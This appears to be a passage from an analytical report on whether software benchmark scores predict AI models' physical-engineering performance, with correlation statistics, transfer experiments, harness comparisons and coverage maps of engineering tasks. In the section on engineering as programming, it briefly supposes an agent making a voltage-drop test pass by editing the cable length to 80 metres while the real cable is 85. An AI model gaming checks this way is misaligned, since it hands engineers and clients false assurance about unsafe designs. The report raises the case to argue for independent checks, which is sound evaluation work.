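7. Test each device against its brief, including temperature and radio emissions. Then allow one round of corrections and report those results separately, because engineers also expect to revise a first prototype.
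8. Put the working devices into daily use for six months and record each breakdown.
9. Publish the result for every brief on the list, with the costs and the hours of human help.

How much the firm can learn depends on the number of briefs. If the engineers succeed on 80% of the briefs and the AI on 60%, the standard error of that gap would be about 14 points with 20 briefs, too large to be confident that the engineers are better. With 40 briefs it would be 10 points, half the gap.

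This is affordable for simple boards. At Svensson's $200 each, one copy of 80 designs (40 by the AI and 40 by engineers) would cost about $16,000. If an engineer needs 15 hours per design at $100 an hour, the human designs would add $60,000. Assembly, testing and extra copies would add more. The six months of use would cost little, but AI companies would probably release newer models before they ended. The firm could publish the bench results at once and report any breakdowns later. It could also keep the briefs private so that it can give them to the next model.

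## Checking whether software scores predict engineering performance

Software scores are plentiful and physical-engineering scores are scarce, so a buyer may be tempted to judge a model's engineering by its programming. Three different claims could justify this:

- Correlation: models that are good at software are also good at engineering. If so, a buyer could use software scores to draw up a shortlist.
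- Cause: training a model on software improves its engineering. If so, the money AI companies spend on coding would produce better engineers as a by-product.
- Reuse: methods that work for coding agents, such as running tests and trying again, also work on engineering tasks.

A high correlation would not prove either of the other claims. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so software and engineering scores would rise together even if training on code did not improve engineering performance.

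### Software scores for the models in PLE

The obvious way to look for a correlation is to compare software scores with PLE scores for the 14 models that Han and colleagues tested. Ideally, all 14 would have been run on the same software benchmark in the same harness. Nobody appears to have published such a set of scores, but at least nine of the models have a score in one of three partial sets.

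Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, compiled two of the sets from scores on Deng and colleagues' SWE-Bench Pro. Scale AI, which runs the benchmark's leaderboard, tested some models itself, and developers reported most of the other scores. The third set comes from AI Stats, an online collection of reported scores, and contains results on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

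| Model | PLE, best harness | SWE-Bench Pro, run by Scale AI | SWE-Bench Pro, reported | SWE-bench Multilingual, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.6% | | 89.9% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 45.2% | | 81.3% | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.9% | | 80.0% | |
| GLM 5.2 | 25.3% | | 62.1% | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 46.1% | 54.2% | |
| Qwen3 Coder | 6.2% | 38.7% | | 54.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 5.9% | | | 61.1% |
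| MiniMax M2 | 5.3% | | | 56.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.7% | 5.2% | | |

The five models with reported SWE-Bench Pro scores rank in the same order on PLE. That order holds in all seven PLE harnesses, so it doesn't depend on choosing each model's best result. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. But with only five models, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.62 to almost 1.

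Reported scores are also not strictly comparable, because each developer chooses its own harness and settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro has two scores on the same benchmark that differ by eight points. Even in Scale AI's own runs, some models had a limit of 50 steps and others 250. The three models in that column are in the same order on PLE, but the orders of three models would match by chance one time in six.

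Models with nearly equal software scores can have very different engineering scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5 differ by 1.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, but Sonnet 5.5 scores 10.3 points higher on PLE. A firm that compared only their software scores might see little difference and choose Fable 5, which is much weaker at engineering.

A good software score doesn't guarantee a passable engineering score. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 61.1% of the tasks on SWE-bench Multilingual but scored 5.9% on PLE. The models at the bottom of PLE score so close to zero that their order means very little.

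Some of the software scores may be too high as well. At least 175 of Claude Opus 5.5's roughly 657 passes on SWE-Bench Pro were on broken tasks, according to the human reviewers' count in OpenAI's audit. If the model had memorized some of the original fixes, that would not help it with engineering tasks such as sizing a cable.

### How little 14 models can establish

Suppose someone tested all 14 models on one software benchmark and found a correlation of 0.8 with PLE. The usual way to find the margin of error is to convert the correlation, r, to a scale on which chance errors are roughly symmetrical:

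z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

For r = 0.8, z is 1.10. The standard error is 1 ÷ √(14 − 3), or 0.30, so a 95% range for z is 0.51 to 1.69, which converts back to a correlation of about 0.47 to 0.93. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, so software scores might account for anywhere from 22% to 87% of the variation in engineering scores.

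Raising the lower end of the range to 0.7 would take about 75 models. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the models are independent. Seven of the 14 are Claude or Gemini models, and models from the same company share data and training methods.

Release dates cause a further problem. Llama 4 Maverick came out in April 2025, Qwen3 Coder in July 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in early 2026. Their scores rise in that order on both SWE-Bench Pro and PLE, as they probably would on a test of French grammar. A partial correlation estimates how much of the link would remain among models of the same age:

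partial correlation = (r − a × b) ÷ √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

Here a is the correlation of release date with software score, and b is its correlation with engineering score. If r is 0.8 and both a and b are 0.85, the partial correlation is only 0.28. With 14 models, its 95% range would run from −0.32 to 0.72. If a and b are 0.9, the partial correlation is slightly below zero, so release date would explain the whole correlation between the two scores.

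General ability is harder to separate out, because people measure it partly with software tests. Artificial Analysis includes the software benchmark Terminal-Bench in version 4.3 of its general index, which scores GPT-6 Astra at 53, Claude Opus 5 at 51 and Claude Fable 5 at 50. The three models rank in the same order on PLE, with scores of 48.3%, 42.6% and 34.9%. So a general index may predict engineering performance about as well as a coding benchmark does, although this one also understates how far behind Fable 5 is on PLE.

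If software scores and engineering performance correlate because models are improving in general, a buyer who only wants a shortlist can still use the software scores. The scores become misleading when a company improves a model's coding and little else, because they then rise without the general ability that used to rise with them.

### The software and physical tasks in EngDesign

EngDesign has the advantage that the same models took its software and physical tasks under the same conditions. Guo and colleagues included tasks in operating-system design and computer architecture, which are close to software, as well as in mechanical systems and structures. Ten of the model configurations attempted every task, and their published pass rates give these correlations:

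| Tasks compared | Correlation across ten configurations |
|---|---|
| Software-like and mechanical | 0.82 |
| Software-like and structural | −0.15 |
| Software-like and both physical fields together | 0.31 |
| Mechanical and structural | 0.02 |

Software ability appears to predict performance well on the mechanical tasks but not at all on the structural ones. OpenAI's o1, for example, tied for the best result on both kinds of software-like task but had the lowest pass rate on structures. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest pass rate on structures, at 50%, but failed every task in mechanical systems and computer architecture.

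The last row of the table is the most surprising. Mechanical and structural engineering share much of their physics, yet results in one did not predict results in the other. The weak link between software and structural engineering results is therefore not good evidence of a special divide between software and physical work.

The samples are too small for firm conclusions. Each model made 21 attempts at mechanical tasks, so one lucky attempt added almost five points. The 95% range for the highest correlation in the table is 0.38 to 0.95, and for the lowest it is −0.71 to 0.53. The ten configurations cover only seven models, three of which ran at two settings. All seven date from 2025 or earlier. Still, a buyer shouldn't assume that results in one branch of physical engineering predict results in another.

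### Common factors across benchmarks

Larger studies examine whether one general ability explains most benchmark scores. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a coding test and a mathematics test tend to rank models in a similar order. The categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with none for engineering. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises these correlations, because models released several years apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

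Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which combines many scores into a few weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation between models as possible. One sum captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. CadEval, a test of computer-aided design, had a weight of 0.24, almost the same as SWE-bench Verified's 0.23.

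CadEval is the only test of engineering design among the benchmarks with the largest weights. Models with higher general ability also did better on it, but CAD is one of the engineering tasks most like programming. The same might not hold for preparing a cable schedule or a drainage plan. The method may also exaggerate how alike the benchmarks are, because most models had not taken every test and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from the five most similar cases.

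A second, much weaker pattern separated Claude models from the rest. At the time, Claude models were relatively good at working as agents and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named this pattern "Claudiness" and considered two explanations for the common factor:

- In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of task. A developer who improves it improves everything, including engineering that nobody has tested.
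- In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of them at once. Engineering then gets better only if someone invests in it.

Benchmark scores look much the same whether AI skills improve together because they share an underlying ability or because developers work on all of them at once. Epoch AI took the distinctive skill profile of Claude models, which it called "Claudiness", as slight evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. That evidence is from 2025 and was weak even then.

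Other researchers disagree on how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found only one. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) adds time to the analysis, using 14 benchmarks and 39 models from 2019 to 2025. This helps with the problem of release dates, but a factor drawn from existing benchmarks can only describe the kinds of work they test.

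### Task length in different fields

METR measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated this horizon on nine benchmarks in areas such as software, mathematics, science questions and operating a computer by mouse and keyboard. It also included Tesla's self-driving system.

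In software, mathematics and science questions, horizons ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for self-driving grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

AI performance in two fields can therefore improve together and still be far apart. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours in software and a horizon 100 times shorter, or 72 seconds, in another field. METR often assumes that each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. The model would then complete half of two-hour software tasks but only about 2% of two-hour tasks in the other field. Performance in the two fields would still correlate strongly over time, and that correlation would not reveal the gap.

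None of the nine benchmarks covers physical engineering design. The newer results in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR expects horizons to vary greatly between fields, so it would be a mistake to apply a software horizon to building design. PLE can't be used to calculate an engineering horizon, because Han and colleagues report how long agents took but not how long engineers would need.

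### Training on code and testing on engineering

The direct way to test the causal claim is to train a model on more software and see whether it gets better at engineering. Researchers have done parts of this experiment, but apparently not all of it.

*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes models trained further on versions of the same code that differed in structure, then tested on language, general knowledge, mathematics and programming. It also cites earlier work in which training on code improved reasoning unrelated to programming. Training on code could plausibly help with engineering too, since sizing a feeder, like programming, takes several steps in the right order. But the paper's tests did not include CAD, circuits or design.

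Transfer can be limited even between software tasks. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) tested how well agents trained on one kind of coding task could fix bugs in whole repositories. Training on short, self-contained programs helped less than training on writing documentation inside a repository, even though the documentation task was simple. Longer and more complex examples transferred better. Removing the file edits from one set of training examples eliminated much of the benefit.

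Skill at searching a large project and changing the right file seems to have carried over better than skill at writing code. If that applies to engineering too, coding practice might help an agent search one of PLE's project folders without teaching it anything about voltage drop. However, the test used only 50 of the easier SWE-bench tasks, all of them software tasks.

Training on engineering itself can have a large effect. *IndustryForge-27B* (2026) reports that a model's score on writing CAD code rose from 7.82% to 77.88% after training on CAD material, slightly above GPT-5.4's 72.36%. The starting score suggests that general training had taught this model very little CAD. A likely reason, given in *From Intent to Execution* (2025), is that general training includes too few examples of such code for models that read images and text. Part of the gain may come from learning the format and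 function names that the test expected.

GPT-5.4's score could support the opposite view, that a large general model learns CAD without special effort. But OpenAI has not published the model's training data, which may include a lot of CAD code.

The same experiment provides weak evidence about transfer in the other direction. After its CAD training, the model improved on seven of 11 general benchmarks, with an average change of 1.56 points. *IndustryForge-27B* presents this as a positive spillover. But if each score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, seven or more would rise about 27% of the time, so the result is better evidence that CAD training did no general harm than that it helped.

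*BenchCAD* describes a more careful, small-scale experiment in which copies of a two-billion-parameter model were trained with equal amounts of computation and only the mix of training data changed. The experiment tested whether gains extended to families of parts missing from the training data. The same approach would work with software data in place of the CAD data.

### The case of Qwen3 Coder

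Qwen3 Coder, which Alibaba trained specifically for programming, scored between 4.1% and 6.2% on PLE, depending on the harness. These scores don't prove that coding skill fails to transfer to engineering.

Qwen3 Coder's age is a simpler explanation, although Kimi K2 Thinking and MiniMax M2 came out three or four months later and did no better. Qwen3 Coder was also one of only two models in the trials without a reasoning setting.

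The model also wasn't exceptional at coding. Epoch AI's *Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B* lists its score as 27% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work on which the best score is now 85%. Two general models released within two months of it scored 27% and 33%. Because its coding ability was ordinary for its time, its results can't show how exceptional coding ability would affect engineering performance.

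A fairer test would compare Qwen3 Coder with a general model of the same size and age from the same company. PLE's 14 models don't include one. Even a well-matched pair would be a single case, and the two models might differ in more than how much code they were trained on.

### Engineering as programming

Engineers can already write many designs as code, in languages such as CadQuery, Zener and Verilog, which is more evidence for reuse. Once a design is a text file, a coding agent can search it, change one line, rebuild the design and undo a mistake, as it would with any other program.

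Rules can become tests in the same way. The 3% limit on voltage drop in the laboratory's feeder, for example, takes a few lines of Python (the figure for the cable's loss is illustrative):

```python
current = 215      # amperes
length = 80        # metres
loss = 0.0008      # volts per ampere per metre

def test_voltage_drop():
    assert current * length * loss <= 0.03 * 480
```

The test passes at 80 metres but fails if rerouting lengthens the cable to 85 metres. The agent can then choose a thicker cable and run the test again. Son and colleagues' agents used the same loop to revise CAD designs after finite element analysis.

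An agent could also pass the test by changing the length back to 80, even though the cable on site would still be 85 metres long. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Gao, Zhou et al., 2026) identifies this as the main difficulty in moving coding methods to the physical world. People can let a software agent keep trying because the tests are independent of the agent. In a physical setting, someone has to create an independent check, for example by measuring the route from the building model instead of trusting a number the agent typed.

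Gao and colleagues applied the approach to robots. Their agent writes a program that records the objects in view, the state of the task and the robot's next steps, then checks and revises it as it works. The agent outperformed an existing robot-control model on simulated household tasks and completed most of the tabletop tasks tested on a real two-armed robot. This is evidence that coding methods can work outside software, but the tests involved operating robots rather than designing them, and the researchers were evaluating their own system.

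They also describe an earlier study in which robot programs succeeded much less often after researchers removed the functions that people had written for them. Engineering agents may also depend on such functions. An agent that can call a trusted function for voltage drop has fewer chances to make a mistake than one that must write its own, so its success is partly due to whoever wrote the function.

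Models may also interpret code more accurately than pictures. In *BenchCAD*, models answered questions about a part more accurately from its program than from images of it. A firm that wants to use AI agents might therefore benefit from storing designs as code where it can. Many firms have only drawings and scanned schedules, which they would need to convert first.

### Coding harnesses on engineering tasks

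PLE tests whether tools used mainly by programmers can be reused for other engineering work. Harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex produced engineering memos, schedules and 3D models, and one of these harnesses got the best overall score.

Changing the harness usually had little effect on scores. Han and colleagues found that a model's scores with its best and worst harnesses differed by 0.7 to 12.1 points, with a median of 3.0. The best and worst models differed by about 50 points. A buyer with limited time should therefore compare models before harnesses.

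Part of the harness effect had little to do with engineering. Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in 16 of its 255 runs in Pi, a minimal harness, but in only six in OpenHands. A run can score zero because the model didn't deliver a usable file or because the design was bad. If the ten extra zeros in Pi had instead been the model's usual score of about 50%, its average in Pi would have risen by two points, most of the 2.6-point gap between the harnesses.

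Strong models show similar differences between harnesses on software tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.7% in Claude Code and 66.1% in Terminus 2, a simpler harness. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in Codex and 50.5% in Terminus 2. The gap was almost 15 points for the smallest version of GPT-5.4. Small models may need more help from the harness, so a firm that plans to run one on its own computers should test it in several harnesses.

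The median of 3 points doesn't measure how much coding methods contribute to engineering. All seven public harnesses let the model open files, run code and revise its work, so switching between them doesn't change the basic method. To measure that contribution, someone would have to run the same model on the same tasks without those abilities, then add them one at a time.

### An experiment that would measure transfer

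A proper test of the causal claim would start from one model and train several copies of it. Each copy would get the same amount of extra computation but different material. All the copies would then take the same software and engineering tests. The scores below are invented to show how to read the results:

| Extra training | Software score | Engineering score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% |
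| General text | 42% | 23% |
| Software tasks | 60% | 26% |
| Engineering tasks | 45% | 50% |

In this example, software training raised the engineering score from 20% to 26%, but general text alone raised it to 23%, so only three of the six points are evidence of transfer from software. Direct engineering training raised the score 27 points more than general text did, so software training was about one-ninth as effective for the same amount of computation. Without the copy trained on general text, the estimated effect of software training would have been twice its real effect.

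The software and engineering tasks need to match in everything except the subject. A software task might change one limit in a program and require the agent to update every part that depends on it. The matching engineering task could lengthen a feeder and require the agent to recheck the voltage drop, the cable size and the space in the tray. Both tasks in a pair should have similar numbers of files and similar instructions, give the agent the same chance to run checks, and take a specialist in the task's field about the same time.

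Each engineering task should come in two forms, one written as code and one as ordinary drawings and spreadsheets. If software training improves performance only on the coded form, the model has probably learned to handle the format rather than to do more engineering.

Some tasks should also have a version with essential information missing, to check whether models can pass without it. If a model can pass an engineering task without the project documents, the task doesn't test whether the model can use them. Gao and colleagues trained a robot controller without its instructions, and it still succeeded in 92.3% of trials, compared with 96.2% when it had them.

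Programmers and engineers should then attempt both sets of tasks, with the same files and time limits as the models. If the programmers do as well as the engineers on the engineering tasks, those tasks don't require engineering knowledge, and a gain on them would be weak evidence of transfer. The human results would also show whether the paired tasks are equally difficult. Researchers could use the completion times to calculate an engineering time horizon on METR's scale.

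If the difference between two copies' scores on a task has a standard deviation of 30 points, the experiment would need about 280 engineering tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect, and about 780 for the same chance of detecting a three-point effect. At the average that Han and colleagues paid engineers for each PLE task, 280 tasks would cost about $1.1 million. A cheaper plan would use small design problems with simulators for most of the set, plus a few dozen complete assignments to check whether the result holds for realistic work.

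Training also involves chance, so the researchers should train each copy at least three times with different random settings. They should write new tasks and keep them private until the trial is over.

A university could do all this with a small open model. The result might not apply to the largest models, which have already been trained on a great deal of code and may gain less from more of it. Only the companies that make those models can run the experiment on them, because only they can train copies from the same starting point.

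## Finding the engineering work that no benchmark covers

A score on a software benchmark is weak evidence about physical engineering, so a buyer needs to know which engineering work has been tested directly. Coverage maps help by comparing the tasks in benchmarks with an official list of job tasks. For American jobs, the usual list is O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes each occupation as a set of tasks.

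### How a coverage map counts

*A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks chosen by Mercor with the 18,797 tasks in O*NET's 923 occupations. An AI judge tagged each benchmark prompt with every task it seemed to match. For instance, a request to correct a drainage estimate would match a civil engineer's task of estimating quantities and costs. A task counts as covered if at least five prompts match it, and an occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is covered.

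On this measure, benchmarks cover 19 of the 56 occupations in architecture and engineering, or 34%. In computing and mathematics they cover 29 of 36, or 81%. The totals for the whole economy are 208 occupations and 924 tasks.

An occupation counts as covered if benchmarks test at least one of its tasks, so most of its tasks can still be untested. The 208 covered occupations have 924 covered tasks, an average of 4.4 each, while O*NET lists an average of about 20 tasks per occupation. Benchmarks cover 34% of engineering occupations by this measure, but they probably cover a much smaller share of engineering work.

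Mercor also estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. This figure covers all occupations, not just engineering. It is also approximate, because O*NET records how often people do a task but not how long it takes each time.

In *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026), researchers first asked language models for the missing durations directly, but the tasks added up to more hours than people work in a week. They then asked a model only which of two tasks takes longer, and used a linear program, a standard method for finding values that satisfy several limits at once, to find durations that fit the rankings, the frequencies and the length of a working day. For example, if an engineer does three calculations and one site visit in an eight-hour day, and the model ranks the visit as longer than a calculation, the visit could take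 anything from two to eight hours. Comparisons with other tasks narrow the range, but a survey of engineers' time would be better evidence.

### What makes the count too high or too low

Several of Mercor's choices affect how much coverage the map shows:

| Choice | Effect on measured coverage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At least five prompts per task | Lowers it | A task with one to four prompts counts as uncovered |
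| An AI judge that can match one prompt to several tasks | Could raise or lower it | Loose matches add coverage and missed matches remove it |
| A list of 29 benchmarks | Lowers it | Any benchmark missing from the list could only have added coverage |
| Only agent tasks that leading models can't yet do reliably | Lowers it | Question sets and saturated benchmarks don't count |
| A limit on the number of benchmarks per job family | Lowers it most in software | Software has the most benchmarks to leave out |

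The limit per job family probably makes the gap between software and physical engineering look smaller than it is. Without the limit, computing could gain at most seven more covered occupations, but its covered tasks would have many more prompts.

Requiring five prompts is a strict threshold for mapping which engineering work benchmarks cover, but five are too few for a buyer to judge how well a model does that work. If a model passes four out of five, its true success rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%.

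Mercor checked the judge's tags against human experts' tags only on its own APEX benchmarks, which test professional services, medicine and software engineering. The check is therefore weak evidence that the judge tags physical engineering correctly.

Mercor also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells material that could fill the gaps it reports. It pays its experts $4 million a day, and Han and colleagues, whose PLE tasks it helped to create, call it their data vendor. In its favour, Mercor describes most of these biases itself and calls the results provisional.

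### An academic map with a similar result

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) mapped 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks to O*NET. A language model labeled each occupation's tasks as digital or physical. By its labels, 71% of the work in architecture and engineering was digital, yet that field accounted for only 0.7% of 19,179 benchmark examples, or about 134. Computing and mathematics dominated the benchmarks, although they provide 7.6% of US employment.

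The academic map supports Mercor's main finding, but the two results are not fully independent because Mercor adapted its tagging from Wang and colleagues' method. Wang and colleagues' human check covered 90 examples. If engineering makes up 0.7% of examples, a random sample of that size would usually contain one engineering example or none.

None of the 43 benchmarks is dedicated to physical engineering design, which is one reason engineering's share is so low. Adding one could raise the share without covering much more engineering work. For example, DrafterBench has 1,920 tasks, all revisions to single drawings. If Wang and colleagues had included 300 of them, as they did for many large benchmarks, engineering's share would have tripled to about 2%.

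Han and colleagues' own comparison of engineering benchmarks has the same imbalance. They count 2,452 professional physical-engineering tasks in six benchmarks, and 78% of them come from DrafterBench. Another 288 are power-systems questions from ElecBench. A large number of tasks can therefore cover only a small part of an engineer's job.

Wang and colleagues think benchmark makers choose work that is convenient to test, with clear instructions and easily checked answers. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares this to searching under a streetlight and describes complex benchmarks as a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do a job.

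### A civil engineer's 17 tasks

For a single occupation, a buyer can make a more detailed map by hand. O*NET OnLine lists 17 tasks for civil engineers. The table compares them with PLE, which has the most realistic civil engineering tasks, and with the other engineering benchmarks in Han and colleagues' comparison. "Tested" means a benchmark includes the work and grades the result. "Partly" means it covers only some of the work, usually the paperwork. "Outside" means none of these benchmarks appears to include the work, though a specialised test may exist elsewhere.

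| Civil engineer's task | Status | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate loads, gradients, water flows and stresses | Tested | Foundation, drainage and structural checks |
| Analyse surveys, maps and drawings | Tested | Most PLE project folders |
| Estimate quantities and costs | Tested | The bond estimate |
| Direct engineering work and ensure that it follows regulations | Partly | Code checks, but no staff to direct |
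| Design transport or hydraulic systems | Partly | Access roads and utility routes on a campus |
| Advise managers and industrial clients | Partly | Written memos |
| Prepare or present public reports | Partly | Formal letters and reports, but no presentations |
| Design environmentally sound structures | Partly | A site layout that avoids wetlands |
| Identify and manage environmental risks | Partly | The same layout, with the wetlands already marked |
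| Manage construction, operation or maintenance on site | Outside | |
| Inspect sites | Outside | |
| Carry out or direct surveying | Outside | |
| Test soils and materials | Outside | Some folders contain finished test reports |
| Study traffic or environmental conditions | Outside | |
| Clean up contaminated sites | Outside | |
| Design systems for disposing of toxic waste | Outside | |
| Use drones to survey and inspect | Outside | |

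Three tasks are tested, six are partly tested and eight are outside. Some of these labels are debatable, and PLE's private tasks may include work that Han and colleagues don't describe. Even so, Mercor's rule would count the whole occupation as covered if cost estimates were the only task with five matching prompts.

VAView's *Civil Engineers*, a careers page based on an older version of O*NET, lists 11 of the tasks as core and the rest as supplemental. Eight of the core tasks are at least partly tested. The three untested ones are site inspection, surveying and managing work on site.

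A count of tasks may also exaggerate how much of the working day engineers spend outside. In O*NET's survey, 76% of civil engineers spent more than half their time sitting, and 75% worked indoors every day. A benchmark of desk work could therefore cover a large share of their hours but miss the site visits where they discover mistakes in that work.

### Inspection and physical testing

An inspector compares what the contractor built with what the drawings show. PLE tests a small part of this. The agent has to recognise which drawings are out of date, but it never has to notice that a cable tray on a real wall is in the wrong place. People who inspect sites consider the work important. O*NET OnLine's *Civil Engineering Technologists and Technicians* lists inspection with an importance of 78 out of 100, compared with 77 for drawing detailed plans.

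At least one benchmark, FieldWorkArena, covers work in the field. It has 440 tasks and is one of only two benchmarks that Wang and colleagues class as physical. For a private test, a firm could give an agent photographs of finished work with known defects, and count both the defects it finds and its false alarms. However, the photographer would already have decided where to look, and deciding that is a large part of an inspector's skill.

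In physical testing, someone has to take the right sample before the calculations can begin. NICET, which certifies engineering technicians, requires candidates in soils testing to have shown repeatedly that they can do practical jobs such as finding a location from the plans, choosing where and how many density tests to make, and recording the limitations of the results. An agent could attempt some of these jobs, such as choosing the test locations, from a site plan. PLE's foundation checks begin later, when the measurements are already in a report.

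### Fabrication, commissioning and maintenance

Mechanical engineers choose manufacturing methods and oversee fabrication, according to VAView's *Mechanical Engineers*. A CAD grader can reject a wall that is too thin to make, but the CAD benchmarks don't test whether an agent can choose between casting and machining a bracket, or decide what to do when a supplier delivers the wrong alloy. People did the assembly in the builds that used Claude's circuit designs.

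The same list includes overseeing installation, operation, maintenance and repair to make sure that equipment works as specified. PLE includes some of the paperwork for this stage. For example, an agent may have to decide from documents whether electrical equipment is ready to switch on, or write a letter to close out a project. The agent doesn't have to run the equipment, watch the readings or work out why two systems that passed separate tests fail when used together. Buildrix includes building operation and control, but its eight projects are too few to represent the maintenance of most equipment.

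### Fault diagnosis on real equipment

Roadtrip Nation, a careers site that uses O*NET data, lists investigating equipment failures among a mechanical engineer's tasks. This work resembles fixing a software bug, except that each reading on a real pump takes a technician's time and may require a shutdown.

Suppose a pump delivers too little water, and there are eight equally likely causes. An engineer whose readings each rule out half the remaining causes needs three readings, while one who checks the causes one at a time needs an average of 4.4. A test that supplies every reading at the start can't measure this difference. A better test would let the agent request readings from a technician or a realistic simulator, and would score both the diagnosis and the number of readings it took.

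### Negotiation and sign-off

O*NET lists negotiating and resolving conflicts among the work activities of civil engineers, and 48% of those surveyed considered dealing with customers or the public very important. Wang and colleagues found that agent benchmarks barely cover interaction with other people. Their list includes two social benchmarks, Sotopia and STSS, but neither tests engineering.

PLE includes replying to a plan reviewer's comments, which is one step in a negotiation. The reviewer never writes back, so the agent doesn't have to handle a refusal or decide which change to concede. A firm could test these skills by having an experienced engineer play the regulator, working from a fixed list of which requirements can change and which can't. The grader would then check whether the final agreement is safe, legal and affordable for the client.

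No benchmark can test legal responsibility for a design. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that 78.9% of US civil engineers needed credentials for their jobs in 2023. But a firm can test how well engineers review a design before signing it. It could put known errors into a set of AI-produced designs, then measure how many the responsible engineer finds and how long the review takes. If engineers miss more errors when AI work is neatly presented, better presentation could make a design more dangerous.

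### Reliability over many years

Estimating a low failure rate for a physical product requires a long trial or many copies. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of devices fail each year, a tester needs about 300 device-years without a failure. That could mean 300 devices for one year or 30 devices for ten years. Only the ten-year trial would reveal parts that wear out in their eighth year.

Engineers often run trials that use heat, vibration or repeated loading to make products age faster. An agent could help plan such a trial, and a benchmark could grade the plan. The products would still have to go through the trial, and the results would apply to the design tested, not to every design the agent might produce.

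### Chemical, nuclear and aerospace engineering

PLE has no tasks in chemical, nuclear or aerospace engineering. Its results are relevant to the pumps and cables in a chemical plant, but not to choosing a reaction or preventing a runaway reaction. EngDesign has a closer task, which is to design a controller for a stirred tank, but someone else has already chosen the process. Nuclear and aerospace engineers also use skills that PLE tests, such as sizing pipes and checking stresses. PLE doesn't test the design of a reactor core or an aircraft's flight controls.

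Benchmarks for smaller disciplines may take longer to appear. Mercor found that benchmarks are more likely to cover tasks in occupations with a larger total wage bill. The 368,900 civil engineers in the US earn roughly $37 billion a year in total, if each earns the median wage. Nuclear engineering employs far fewer people, so a benchmark company has less reason to pay for tasks in that field, even though a mistake there could be much more serious.

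A firm can check the architecture and engineering section of Mercor's map to see whether any benchmark covers its occupation. The map includes only 29 benchmarks, so if none does, it is still worth looking for recent specialist tests before paying for a new one.
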